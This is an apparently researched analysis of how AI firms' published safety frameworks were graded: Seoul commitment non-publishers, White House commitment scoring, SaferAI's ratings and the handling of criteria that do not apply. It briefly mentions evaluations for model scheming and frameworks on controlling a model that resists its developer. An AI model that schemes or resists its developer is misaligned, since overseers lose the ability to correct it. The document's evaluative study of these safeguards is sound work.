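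Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2025, and by the end of that year it had released Mistral Large 3, an open model several times the size of its predecessor. For a model classed as posing systemic risk, the Code requires Mistral to write the kind of safety framework it had failed to publish by the Seoul deadline, but to give it to a regulator. Developers must publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk, so Mistral could comply fully without making a framework public.

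Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, was the only Chinese firm among the original sixteen. It released GLM-4 in January 2024 and a stronger version that August, and it published the weights of some smaller models. In January 2025, a month before the deadline, the US government put it on a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. Later that year it renamed itself Z.ai and published the weights of its leading model, GLM-4.5. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

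In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the firms whose leaders had spoken more openly about existential risk. It said none of them had turned this talk into quantitative safety plans. For the other three firms, this criticism was about what their frameworks contained, but Z.ai had no framework.

Chinese regulation may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe rules that require a company to register a public-facing model and pass a security assessment before release. A recommended national standard adds 31 risks to test for, mostly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. These rules are considerably stricter than anything in the Seoul text and take up much of a safety team's time, but they mainly address harms other than catastrophe. The researchers also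 cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

This can't be the whole explanation, because any firm waiting for a Chinese template has had one since July 2025. That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a full framework with warning levels and red lines for hacking, biological threats and loss of control, which they intended other Chinese developers to adopt as a model.

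### Two later signatories with opposite histories

01.AI and MiniMax both joined too late for the tracker, and neither had published a framework by the end of 2025, but they have little else in common.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023. In 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked among the leading models on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. In January 2025 Lee said that the company would stop training the very largest models, and 01.AI set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business to continue such work. 01.AI turned to building business applications, partly on the open models of its rival DeepSeek. When the UK government added 01.AI to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, the company had already announced that it was leaving the frontier development that the commitments were meant to govern.

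MiniMax, by contrast, expanded its model development. It published the weights of a large model for the first time in January 2025, then released M1 in June and M2 in October. On release, M2 was one of the strongest open models available. Like Z.ai, MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. If The Midas Project had applied its February test to all twenty signatories, MiniMax would have received the same mark as the firm described above, even though MiniMax had more and more for a framework to govern and that firm had less and less.

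### Is a single F fair?

The best argument for giving all these firms the same mark is that they all made the same promise with the same deadline. A grader who starts to accept excuses must decide which are good enough, and the firms least willing to disclose anything would benefit most. Judging by Mistral's own benchmark scores, an exemption for firms "behind the frontier" would have covered it in February 2025. A firm like Inflection could also have earned a better mark, or at least made the F look unreasonable, by publishing one page that said "we have stopped training frontier models, and here is what we would do before we started again."

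But Johnston intended the letter as a grade for quality, and it measures quality badly. Mistral has no framework to assess, and Samsung published a fairly sensible document about another subject. The tracker had a middle category, partial compliance, which Samsung and IBM probably missed because the firms in it had at least written about severe risk, as the signatories had promised to do. That is a defensible place to draw the line, but it means that IBM got no more credit for its document than Zhipu, which published nothing.

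The six Fs reveal little about where the danger lies. For Inflection, and later for 01.AI, a missing framework meant mainly that a small company had not done its paperwork. For Samsung and IBM, it meant that a big company had not explained why the paperwork didn't apply to it. Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax are the worrying cases, because their models kept improving and they had not told the public what capability would make them stop. A note beside each F saying whether the firm was still training general-purpose models at scale would have shown this difference without excusing any of them.

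### Six non-publishers, or eight?

Authors give different counts of the signatories that failed to publish. Three of the counts are six, but they do not all cover the same firms, so they are easy to confuse.

| Who counted | When | Signatories covered | Non-publishers | Treatment of IBM and Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 | 6 | Almost certainly among the six |
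| METR, earlier index | 2025 | 20 | 7 | Noted separately |
| METR, later index | December 2025 | 20 | 6 | Noted separately |
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | 20 | 6 | Not mentioned |
| Zhang and colleagues | December 2025 | 20 | 8 | Counted, by implication |

Four of the Midas Project's six firms are also among the six that Stelling and colleagues name: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Midas Project's other two are IBM and Samsung, while the other two that Stelling and colleagues name are 01.AI and MiniMax, making eight firms in all.

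METR's count of firms that had published nothing fell from seven to six when Nvidia published its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. An earlier METR index, which already included xAI's draft, still listed Nvidia as having published nothing. Nvidia seems to have missed the deadline, but the UK government had added it to the signatories only three days before it.

In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assess twelve companies that they say had fulfilled their commitments to publish, and a footnote lists six that had not. That accounts for eighteen of the twenty signatories. They don't explain why IBM and Samsung are missing. The six names are the same as METR's, in the same order, so they most likely took the list from METR and left out the two sentences beneath it, which describe IBM's and Samsung's documents.

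Zhang and colleagues write that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour the commitment. The eight must include the three Chinese firms, although the wording could suggest otherwise, because the METR review that the paper cites lists twelve published frameworks. The paper does not name the eight, but by elimination they are the six on METR's list plus IBM and Samsung.

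The disagreement is therefore about what counts as a safety framework, since everyone accepts the same facts about who published what. There are six non-publishers if any document on AI governance counts, and eight if the document has to address severe risks. Zhang and colleagues think such a policy must contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safety measures planned for each threshold, a commitment to test for those capabilities, and emergency plans. Samsung's document has no such thresholds, and METR says IBM did not publish a framework for managing severe risks. The Seoul text supports the higher number, because the signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks". Eight is the better answer for the end of 2025, and METR's list of six names with a note on the other two is more informative than either number.

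There is less evidence for 2026. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with new or fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. None of the eight is among them. But the index grades only a handful of companies, so it provides almost no evidence about IBM or the Technology Innovation Institute.

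Leaving non-publishers out of a ranking can make the firms that did publish look worse by comparison. Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks, so Cohere is at the bottom of their ranking with 8%, while Mistral, a direct competitor that published nothing, has no score. Johnston gave Mistral an F, which was blunt but at least ranked it below the firms that had made an attempt.

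## What happens to a score when a criterion does not apply?

The choice between marking a firm down and leaving it out also arises within a single scorecard, whenever a criterion assumes something the firm doesn't have. For example, a rule about watermarking AI-made pictures doesn't apply to a firm whose models only write text. How the grader handles that line can change the firm's total by more than twenty percentage points.

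### Four treatments

The options are easiest to compare with an example. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and a firm meets four of the eight that apply to it.

| Treatment | What the grader does | The firm's score | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | Counts the criterion as failed | 4 of 10, 40% | Firms with many lines of business |
| Vacuous pass | Counts the criterion as met | 6 of 10, 60% | Firms that do less |
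| Drop the criterion | Takes it out of the total | 4 of 8, 50% | Firms that can get their weak points struck out |
| Leave the firm out | Publishes no score | None | Firms that would have scored badly |

One formula covers the treatments that produce a score. Give each criterion *i* a weight wᵢ, a mark sᵢ between 0 and 1, and an applicability term aᵢ, which is 1 if the criterion applies to the firm and 0 if it doesn't. Let *d* be the credit that the grader gives for a criterion that doesn't apply. The score is then

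S = Σ wᵢ [aᵢsᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)d] ÷ Σ wᵢ

Setting *d* to 0 scores the criterion zero, and setting it to 1 awards a vacuous pass. Dropping the criterion gives

S = Σ wᵢaᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢaᵢ

Dropping the criteria that don't apply is the same as setting *d* to the firm's average on the criteria that do. A grader who drops them is in effect guessing that the firm would have done as well on them as on the rest, so dropping is not neutral. The formula also shows that the gap between a firm's score under zeros and its score under vacuous passes always equals the share of the total weight that doesn't apply to it, which is two tenths for the firm above.

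Giving a zero for a criterion that doesn't apply is the hardest treatment to game, because a firm gains nothing by claiming that a criterion is irrelevant. But a specialist firm can then never reach full marks, and the easiest way for it to raise its score is to write policies for things it doesn't do. Graders occasionally want such policies, as with plans for a dangerous model that the firm has yet to build.

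A vacuous pass, meaning full marks on a criterion that does not apply, is the right score if the grader is asking whether a company kept its word. "We will watermark any images our systems make" is a conditional promise, and a firm whose systems make no images has not broken it. But most readers take a percentage to mean how much a company has done, and a vacuous pass is a poor measure of that. Not building something can itself be a safety measure, since nobody can misuse a voice cloner that a firm decided not to release. However, a vacuous pass gives the same full marks to a firm that weighed the risk and held back as to one that never thought about voices.

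Leaving a firm out makes sense when too few criteria apply for its score to mean much. Compilers of international rankings have a similar problem with missing statistics, and some set a minimum. According to Saisana, Domínguez-Torreiro and Vertesy (2017), in *Joint Research Centre Statistical Audit of the 2017 Global Innovation Index*, a country was included in that year's ranking only if data existed for at least 66% of the variables in each half of the index, or 36 of 54 input variables and 18 of 27 output variables. The compilers also had to be able to compute at least two of the three parts of every subject area. This second condition stops a country from qualifying with plentiful data about education but almost none about, say, finance.

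A missing statistic differs slightly from an inapplicable criterion, because the country does have a true value that nobody has collected. The floor still carries over well if the grader applies it to criteria that don't fit the firm and not to firms that have disclosed nothing. Otherwise, a firm that expects a low mark could get itself left out by staying silent.

### How the White House study scored sixteen firms

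The best documented case comes from Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments, because they released the mark, reason and source for every decision. They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, a total of 480 decisions, using documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score through what it chose to disclose. They collected the main documents by hand, then ran a language-model search for each company and indicator to catch what they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

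Two of the researchers independently marked all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each mark. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. Two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers said one of the main causes of disagreement was uncertainty over how the commitments applied to each company.

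OpenAI came top with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3%) and Apple came last with 4 (13.3%). The mean score was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the early signatories' businesses better. If so, the scores partly reflect how well the commitments suited each company.

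### Passes for watermarking, zeros for security

Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment in the study, at 92.2%, and fourteen companies got full marks. Yet only eight of the sixteen companies developed models that produce sound or images: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The other eight, Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI, received all four watermarking points by default. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these companies satisfied the indicators "vacuously". The eight companies with something to watermark averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

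The study scored the security of model weights much less generously. The White House commitment covers security controls around the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Wang and colleagues report in their summary of the results that eleven companies scored zero on all three, yet they thought this commitment was unsuitable for companies that largely do not develop models. The study therefore seems to have penalized companies that had little to secure, even though it rewarded companies that had nothing to watermark.

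The abstract gives the average score for weight security as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. Both figures appear in the published conference paper and in the longer version with appendices. The appendix explains the difference. With 16 companies and three indicators, there were 48 possible points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each. That makes eight points, or 16.7%, which the abstract rounds to 17%. The appendix also gives Palantir all three points by default because it is "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge", which raises the total to 11 points, or 22.9%.

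Evidently the team changed its mind about Palantir and updated only some of the numbers. The count of eleven companies scoring zero is correct only if Palantir is one of them, but the overall mean of 53.3% is correct only if Palantir gets its three default points. The appendix is the better source because it gives a reason for each mark. It shows ten companies scoring zero and an average of 22.9%. Excluding Palantir gives 8 of 45 points, or 17.8%, which is probably the most informative of the three figures.

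The default pass raises a problem of consistency. The researchers scored Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, on its AI platform, AIP. They scored Scale AI on a platform too, Donovan, which military and intelligence staff use for planning, but gave it three zeros. Scale AI has 11 points in the appendix's tables, so the same default would have raised it to 14, level with Palantir. The stated reason for the default would also apply to Salesforce, which got three zeros as well. Its flagship in the study was XGen-7B, a small language model that nobody would have called frontier.

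A zero on weight security could therefore mean several things. Salesforce had weights but published nothing specific about protecting them. IBM and Nvidia sell security products to clients and may well use them in their own model training, but did not clearly say so, and Scale AI may have had little to protect.

A criterion can also fail to apply because of how the grader split the text, as happened with the bug-bounty commitment. In the White House text, companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these two options as separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta added AI to an existing program and got half marks. Inflection started a new program and lost the other half because it "did not have an existing bug bounty" to extend. All five seem to have kept their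 promise. Scoring the commitment as one indicator would raise its average from 34.4% to 50%.

### Recalculating the scores

In the study's results, Palantir and Stability AI, which makes image generators, tie at 36.7%, or 11 of 30 points. Stability AI earned three of its points on watermarking, by attaching provenance data to its images, offering a way to check it, and working on the industry standard. Palantir got four points on watermarking, although its flagship products do not generate audio or images, according to the appendix. If those four indicators were removed from Palantir's score, it would have 7 of 26 points, or 27%, while Stability AI would stay at 37%.

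That tie depends on the older count, in which Palantir fails weight security. With the three default passes from the appendix, Palantir has 14 points, seven of them for criteria that did not apply to it. It earned the other seven for actions such as joining a government safety consortium, describing what its platform is for, and running a privacy engineering team. The table applies each treatment to the appendix's marks for six companies, four of which signed at Seoul.

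| Company | Indicators that don't apply | Scored zero | Vacuous pass | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 20 of 30, 67% | 24 of 30, 80% | 20 of 26, 77% |
| IBM | 4 | 12 of 30, 40% | 16 of 30, 53% | 12 of 26, 46% |
| Cohere | 4 | 9 of 30, 30% | 13 of 30, 43% | 9 of 26, 35% |
| Stability AI | 0 | 11 of 30, 37% | 11 of 30, 37% | 11 of 30, 37% |
| Inflection | 4 | 7 of 30, 23% | 11 of 30, 37% | 7 of 26, 27% |
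| Palantir | 7 | 7 of 30, 23% | 14 of 30, 47% | 7 of 23, 30% |

Anthropic's score barely changes whether the grader counts an inapplicable criterion as a pass or drops it, because Anthropic did well on nearly everything else. Weaker companies' scores change a lot. Cohere doesn't generate images, and it scores about seven points higher than Stability AI if the image indicators count as passes but two points lower if the grader drops them. Palantir's score can be 23% or 47%, depending on which rule the grader uses.

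Scores also depend on how the commitments are weighted. Wang and colleagues also report each company's average with all eight commitments weighted equally, regardless of how many indicators each has. Palantir then scores 44% and Stability AI 30%. But the two commitments that don't apply to Palantir now make up a quarter of the weight in its average, and without them it scores 25%, behind Stability AI.

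Default points account for about one in seven of all the points awarded, and most of them went to companies that signed in September. If each company's score leaves out the indicators it passed by default, the July group averages about 67% and the September group about 37%, and the gap between them widens from 24 percentage points to 30. This strengthens the study's conclusion that early signatories did better.

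Under a minimum-coverage rule like the one in the Global Innovation Index, Palantir's inclusion would depend on whether the rule applied to the whole scorecard or to each commitment. Palantir would pass a two-thirds test on the whole scorecard, because 77% of the indicators apply to it. It would fail a test applied to every commitment, because two of the eight have no applicable indicators. Leaving Palantir out seems reasonable for a ranking of model developers, but it would be odd in a study of who kept their promises, because Palantir did sign.

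### The same choice in the Seoul tracker

In the Seoul tracker, the question applies to whole companies, because The Midas Project counted companies rather than criteria. It reported that most of the sixteen had fallen short, with six in full compliance, and marked none "not applicable".

Suppose that Samsung, IBM and Inflection AI had been marked "not applicable". Dropping them from the count leaves 6 of 13 companies passing, or 46%, so a majority still falls short. Counting them as passes gives 9 of 16, or 56%, and a newspaper could have reported from the same evidence that most companies kept their word.

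Exempting Samsung, IBM and Inflection is a contestable assumption. It rests on Samsung's business in devices, the small size of IBM's models and Inflection's withdrawal from the race to build frontier models, none of which the Seoul text mentions as grounds for exemption. METR singles out only IBM and Samsung. ITU counts all sixteen signatories as frontier-model developers, which would leave none to exempt, and other lists give different totals.

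| Signatories treated as exempt | Dropped from the count | Passed vacuously |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 16, 38% | 6 of 16, 38% |
| IBM, Samsung | 6 of 14, 43% | 8 of 16, 50% |
| IBM, Samsung, Inflection | 6 of 13, 46% | 9 of 16, 56% |
| The same three and the Technology Innovation Institute | 6 of 12, 50% | 10 of 16, 63% |
| All six that received an F | 6 of 10, 60% | 12 of 16, 75% |

Every row below the first is also biased in the group's favor, because it exempts only companies that failed. If lacking a frontier model exempts a firm, the exemption must also cover firms that published a framework anyway. Naver probably had no frontier model. Dropping it along with Samsung, IBM and Inflection gives 5 of 12 if Naver was among the six full compliers, and 6 of 12 if it complied only partially. Whether to exempt Cohere and G42 would also be in question.

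A better approach is to decide whether each component applies. The halting component doesn't apply to a firm without a frontier model. The duty to publish probably applies to every signatory, and if so, 6 of 16 is the right headline figure.

### Who should decide?

The people who draft a commitment are in the best position to settle which companies it applies to. Wang and colleagues advise them to tailor it to each company, or to aim it at one role in the AI supply chain, such as training models or running a platform, and state which companies have that role. Their example is the set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House obtained in 2024, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties, reflecting the different platforms through which such images could spread.

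Separate commitments for each role in the supply chain would have worked well for Palantir, which could have signed a promise about how it deploys other firms' models and none about guarding weights. They would have helped less at Seoul, where even Samsung and IBM train their own language models and so have the same role as OpenAI, regardless of how capable those models are.

When the drafters haven't decided whether a criterion applies, the company or the grader must. The company knows far more about its own products, but it also benefits from a higher score. Dropping a criterion raises a firm's score whenever its mark on that criterion is below its average, so a company allowed to choose has an incentive to call its weakest criteria irrelevant. The incentive is stronger under a vacuous pass, because excluding any criterion on which the firm would get less than full marks raises its score.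 A company can exclude a criterion by defining its product narrowly.

The White House study shows how this could happen, even though the researchers, not the companies, picked the flagships. Nvidia's flagship was a language model, Nemotron-4 340B, so Nvidia got its four watermarking points, although it also offered image generators to business customers. Apple's listed flagship was also a family of language models, but Apple got zeros because the researchers took its image tools into account. Treated like Nvidia, Apple would have had 8 points instead of 4. The zeros are probably right, since the White House commitment covers any publicly available system within its scope, but by the same reasoning the researchers should have looked more closely at Nvidia's image generators.

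Audio raised a similar problem. Amazon got the point for marking AI-made audio because its Nova models produced none. Stability AI was scored on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which produces only images, and got a zero for audio. Stability AI had a separate audio generator, which may be the reason, but the study's rule about flagships doesn't explain the difference.

It is safer to let graders decide whether a criterion applies than to let companies decide, but these cases suggest that graders need a written rule. The two scorers could have recorded whether each indicator applied before they marked it, which would have separated disagreements about scope from disagreements about evidence. They would also have had to agree on one answer for Palantir and Scale AI. Graders have to decide for each criterion, not for each firm, because the White House commitment on testing covers "models or systems" while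 the one on protection covers model weights. Palantir's platform is a system that testers can attack, so its zeros for red-teaming are fair even if it has no weights to guard.

A criterion should apply until the company has publicly explained why it doesn't, with evidence that outsiders can check, and the grader has accepted the reason. For the Seoul signatories, this rule would produce a different list from METR's. Inflection would have a case for exemption from the duties that concern future models, because its chief executive said publicly that it would stop competing to build them. Samsung and IBM had much stronger excuses, but they would get no exemption until they explained them publicly.

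An exemption also has to lapse, because a company that has no image generator in January may release one in March. A pass carried over from when the criterion did not apply would hide that change. Checking again at each major release takes little work. The grader can also print the share of criteria that applied next to each score, so readers can see that Palantir's 30% is based on 23 indicators and Stability AI's 37% on all 30.

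## How did detailed ratings treat firms behind the frontier?

SaferAI's raters scored twelve safety frameworks on all 65 of their criteria, with no option to mark one "not applicable". They therefore assessed Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, on the same criteria as OpenAI, including how it would control a model that resisted its developer. Stelling and colleagues published a score and a reason for each of the 780 combinations of firm and criterion. These show that firms behind the frontier often lost points on matters that had little to do with how capable their models were.

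### How SaferAI scored a framework

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the firm looks for and how it thinks they could turn into harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the firm will accept, and which test results would tell it that a model is too close to that limit.
- Risk treatment covers the firm's safeguards and how it checks that they still work.
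- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can object to them and who audits the process.

Raters scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm got 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Definite commitments scored higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

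The raters also weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, and the weights multiply. A risk committee of senior managers, for instance, is a quarter of the decision-making mark, which is a quarter of the governance mark, which is a quarter of the total. A perfect score on that criterion therefore adds about 1.6 points out of 100.

These criteria apply a standard borrowed from aviation and other high-risk industries, which members of the same team had set out in a 2025 risk management framework. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and don't claim that AI firms could meet it today. A firm that combined the best mark any of the twelve firms earned on each criterion would reach only 51%. The highest actual score, 34%, was therefore measured against a very demanding standard, and a low score doesn't show that a firm is reckless.

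Alaga and colleagues had suggested a more flexible standard in 2024. They broke their seven criteria into 21 indicators and defined each grade partly by whether the firm's effort was "commensurate with the stakes". An A requires effort that clearly matches the stakes, and an F means the effort falls far short of them. A grader could therefore give a short framework a respectable mark if the firm's models could do little damage. SaferAI's scale does not adjust for the stakes. The 2024 paper contained only sample grades for unnamed frameworks, so the idea remained untested.

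SaferAI based its ratings only on the firms' frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, had also counted model cards (developers' documents on a model's abilities and limits) and research papers. It dropped these partly because firms publish such different amounts that counting everything could favour the large ones. The other reasons were that a research paper may describe a one-off experiment rather than a lasting commitment, and that model cards vary in depth even within one company.

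Grading only the framework document removed an advantage for prolific publishers, but it made scores depend on what each firm included in that document. Microsoft got the top mark for internal audit because it wrote in its framework that its ordinary corporate audit procedures apply. Amazon and Nvidia got zero because their frameworks didn't mention internal auditors, though companies of their size almost certainly have them. The researchers acknowledge that scores may be too low for firms with good internal practices but thin documents, and too high for firms with good documents but poor follow-through.

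The detailed ratings also checked whether a firm had a process, not whether the process was good. A firm could earn points for defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. This matters most for firms behind the frontier, whose thresholds may go untested for years.

The scores are somewhat noisy, so a gap of a point or two between firms is too small to mean much. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. Nobody scored the frameworks twice independently, so there is no agreement rate like the 75.6% that Wang and colleagues reported for the White House study. The paper also gives G42's mark for internal audit as 10%, 25% and 50% on different pages, a difference worth up to one point in its total.

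### The ranking

These are the scores from the paper's main results. The totals in its appendix are up to one point higher for some firms.

| Firm | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
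| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five" because their models led in capability at the time. Those five average 25%, and the other seven average 15%. But the ranking doesn't follow capability very closely. G42 scored higher than three of the five, and a firm outside the five got the best mark on 24 of the 65 criteria.

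G42 ranked third, ahead of Google DeepMind, only because of its governance score. Google DeepMind scored higher on the other three dimensions, and without governance G42 would fall to fifth. G42 earned 90% each for having a Frontier AI Governance Board with named members, committing to annual external audits, and saying what it would share with industry and the UAE government. Google DeepMind's score fell because a later version of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with a vague reference to an appropriate governance function.

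Promising a committee takes less work than testing a model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The researchers offer two explanations for the strong marks outside the frontier five. The leaders could learn from these firms, or firms behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their promises and so find ambitious ones easier to publish. The researchers scored only documents, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

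G42 had also written its framework with SaferAI's help. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and published the quotations behind each mark, so readers can check for favouritism. Even without favouritism, a framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to cover the subjects SaferAI thinks a framework should cover, so G42's third place is weak evidence that other graders would rate it as highly.

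Other graders rank the firms differently. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman that also considers research and model cards, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Planning for a model the firm doesn't have

A firm behind the frontier has to write a plan for a model it hasn't built. The smaller and less AI-focused firms on SaferAI's list did this in quite different ways and lost points for different omissions.

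Magic, a coding start-up, was the most explicit about its distance from the frontier. Its *AGI Readiness Policy*, from July 2024, committed it to comparing its models with publicly available ones. Once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Magic would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. Magic scored 25% for numerical thresholds, and no firm scored higher.

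SaferAI rewards firms for specifying safeguards in advance, so it gives little credit for a promise to write most of the plan later. Magic's decision to postpone that work was a reasonable use of a small firm's time, but the firm scored 11% overall, including 6% for security against model theft, zero for sharing evaluation results and 10% for governance.

Amazon deferred less. It set one threshold each for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking, and for automating AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it would help a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, and would help materially more than public research and tools such as internet search do. Since Amazon compares its models with these resources, its rank among AI developers doesn't directly affect the threshold.

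Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses one of the thresholds until it has suitable safeguards. It doesn't promise to stop developing the model, and in some passages it rules out only public deployment, which leaves room for use inside the company. The raters gave it 25% for its policy on halting.

Amazon's best result was 74% for security measures, the highest of the twelve. It earned this with nearly three pages on how it protects its cloud computing business, so an established business helped a firm that isn't considered the leader in AI. Amazon lost points because it didn't explain why it left out manipulation and loss of control, described no method for working out how a capability could lead to harm, and gave no schedule for repeating its tests.

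G42 tied its security goals and safeguards to levels of capability, so the strictest apply only if its models reach the highest level. It got 90% for its security goals, the top mark. It described its deployment safeguards in detail for the first three levels but not for the fourth and highest. Its weakest area within risk treatment was loss of control, where it got 2%. It also made few promises to share test results.

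Nvidia's framework resembles a product-safety system. The company scores hazards by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, and it keeps a list of hazards mapped to its products. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere both emphasise risks in particular domains, while other firms concentrate on catastrophes. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia will at first restrict access to the weights to essential staff. Nvidia scored 75% for risk culture, the highest of the twelve, because it runs safety drills and interviews its engineers about early warning signs. It scored 2% for monitoring dangerous capabilities because it gave no test schedule and didn't explain how its testers would match the effort of a determined attacker.

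Naver evaluates its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. SaferAI gave it 90% for this, behind only Anthropic. It also got 90% for leaving final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. But Naver didn't describe any security measures or explain how harm might come about, and it didn't connect its few safeguards to particular test results. Without its governance marks, it would have finished last, slightly below Cohere.

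### Cohere leaves out autonomy

Most of these firms left some risks out of their frameworks without giving a reason. Cohere did explain why it left out the risk that models might act autonomously or copy themselves. It said that studies of how likely this was were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lacked clear threat models because the field was so new. According to the main results, Cohere also excluded radiological and nuclear risks. SaferAI's summary of the company lists chemical and biological weapons as excluded too, so the two descriptions can't both be right.

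SaferAI's criteria leave room for a refusal like this. A firm that omits a risk can still earn marks if it justifies the omission with academic literature, its own threat modelling or the opinion of named outside experts. If the justification scores more than 50%, the firm can also get credit for covering the risks properly. This is SaferAI's closest equivalent to a "not applicable" mark, and a firm has to argue for it in public. None of the twelve firms scored above 50%. OpenAI came closest with exactly 50%, and Cohere got 10%.

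The raters fairly objected that Cohere hadn't explained how it reached the decision or what would change it. Thin evidence in early 2025 was a reason to expect little from studies at the time, but also to look again later. Evaluators have since made progress, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research ability and of scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own ends. Cohere's models may still be far from either ability, but the company had named no finding that would make it reconsider.

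Cohere also had a point, because the firms that did cover loss of control proposed very little to guard against it. The median mark for these safeguards was 6%, and even OpenAI got only 30%. Several firms described research they hoped to do. A firm could gain a little credit for mentioning the risk while being no better prepared for it than Cohere.

The refusal lowered Cohere's score very little. The two criteria on covering risks and justifying omissions are together worth 10% of the total, and Cohere got 10% on each. If it had matched the median firm on them, its overall score would have risen from 8% to about 9%. With full marks on both, which no firm came near, it would have reached about 17%, still just below the median.

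Cohere finished last mainly because it left out important details about the risks it acknowledged. The raters found no risk thresholds, no level at which safeguards would have to improve and no statement of how much risk was too much. Cohere got 5% for risk analysis, 7% for governance and zero for monitoring dangerous capabilities. Having weak models is less of an excuse for these gaps, because Cohere could have said how good at hacking a future model would have to be before it changed its plans, even if no current model was close.

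Cohere's one strong result was for its method of ranking harms by likelihood and severity, which earned 75%, the highest mark of the twelve firms. That criterion carries so little weight that the mark added less than half a point to Cohere's total.

### Weak frameworks got a score and missing ones didn't

Cohere is last of twelve in SaferAI's ranking because the ranking omits the eight signatories that have published no safety framework. Leaving them out suits a study of what frameworks commit companies to, but SaferAI's own scale would support scoring them at 0%, the mark for a firm that hasn't mentioned a matter. Including them at 0% would lower the median from 18% to between 10% and 11% and place Cohere twelfth of twenty, with the eight tied below it.

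A zero would be accurate for Mistral and Zhipu but not quite fair to IBM and Samsung, which published documents about other risks and might earn a few points for governance.

Leaving non-publishers out also gives them a reason not to publish. If Mistral published a framework as thin as Cohere's, it would go from having no score to being joint last, and the average across published frameworks would fall from 19% to 18%. Mistral and the industry would both look worse, although the public would know more. Listing non-publishers at the bottom of the table would remove that penalty for publishing.

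### The Future of Life Institute's nine companies

The Future of Life Institute didn't require companies to have a framework, so it could grade Mistral. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, up from eight in the December 2025 edition. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that few grades in the December edition were above a C.

The institute chooses companies that have deployed the most capable models available, or that once did and still invest in new frontier systems. It looked at the April 2026 Arena leaderboard, where users vote on models' answers, and at signs of continued investment. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek was outside the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily.

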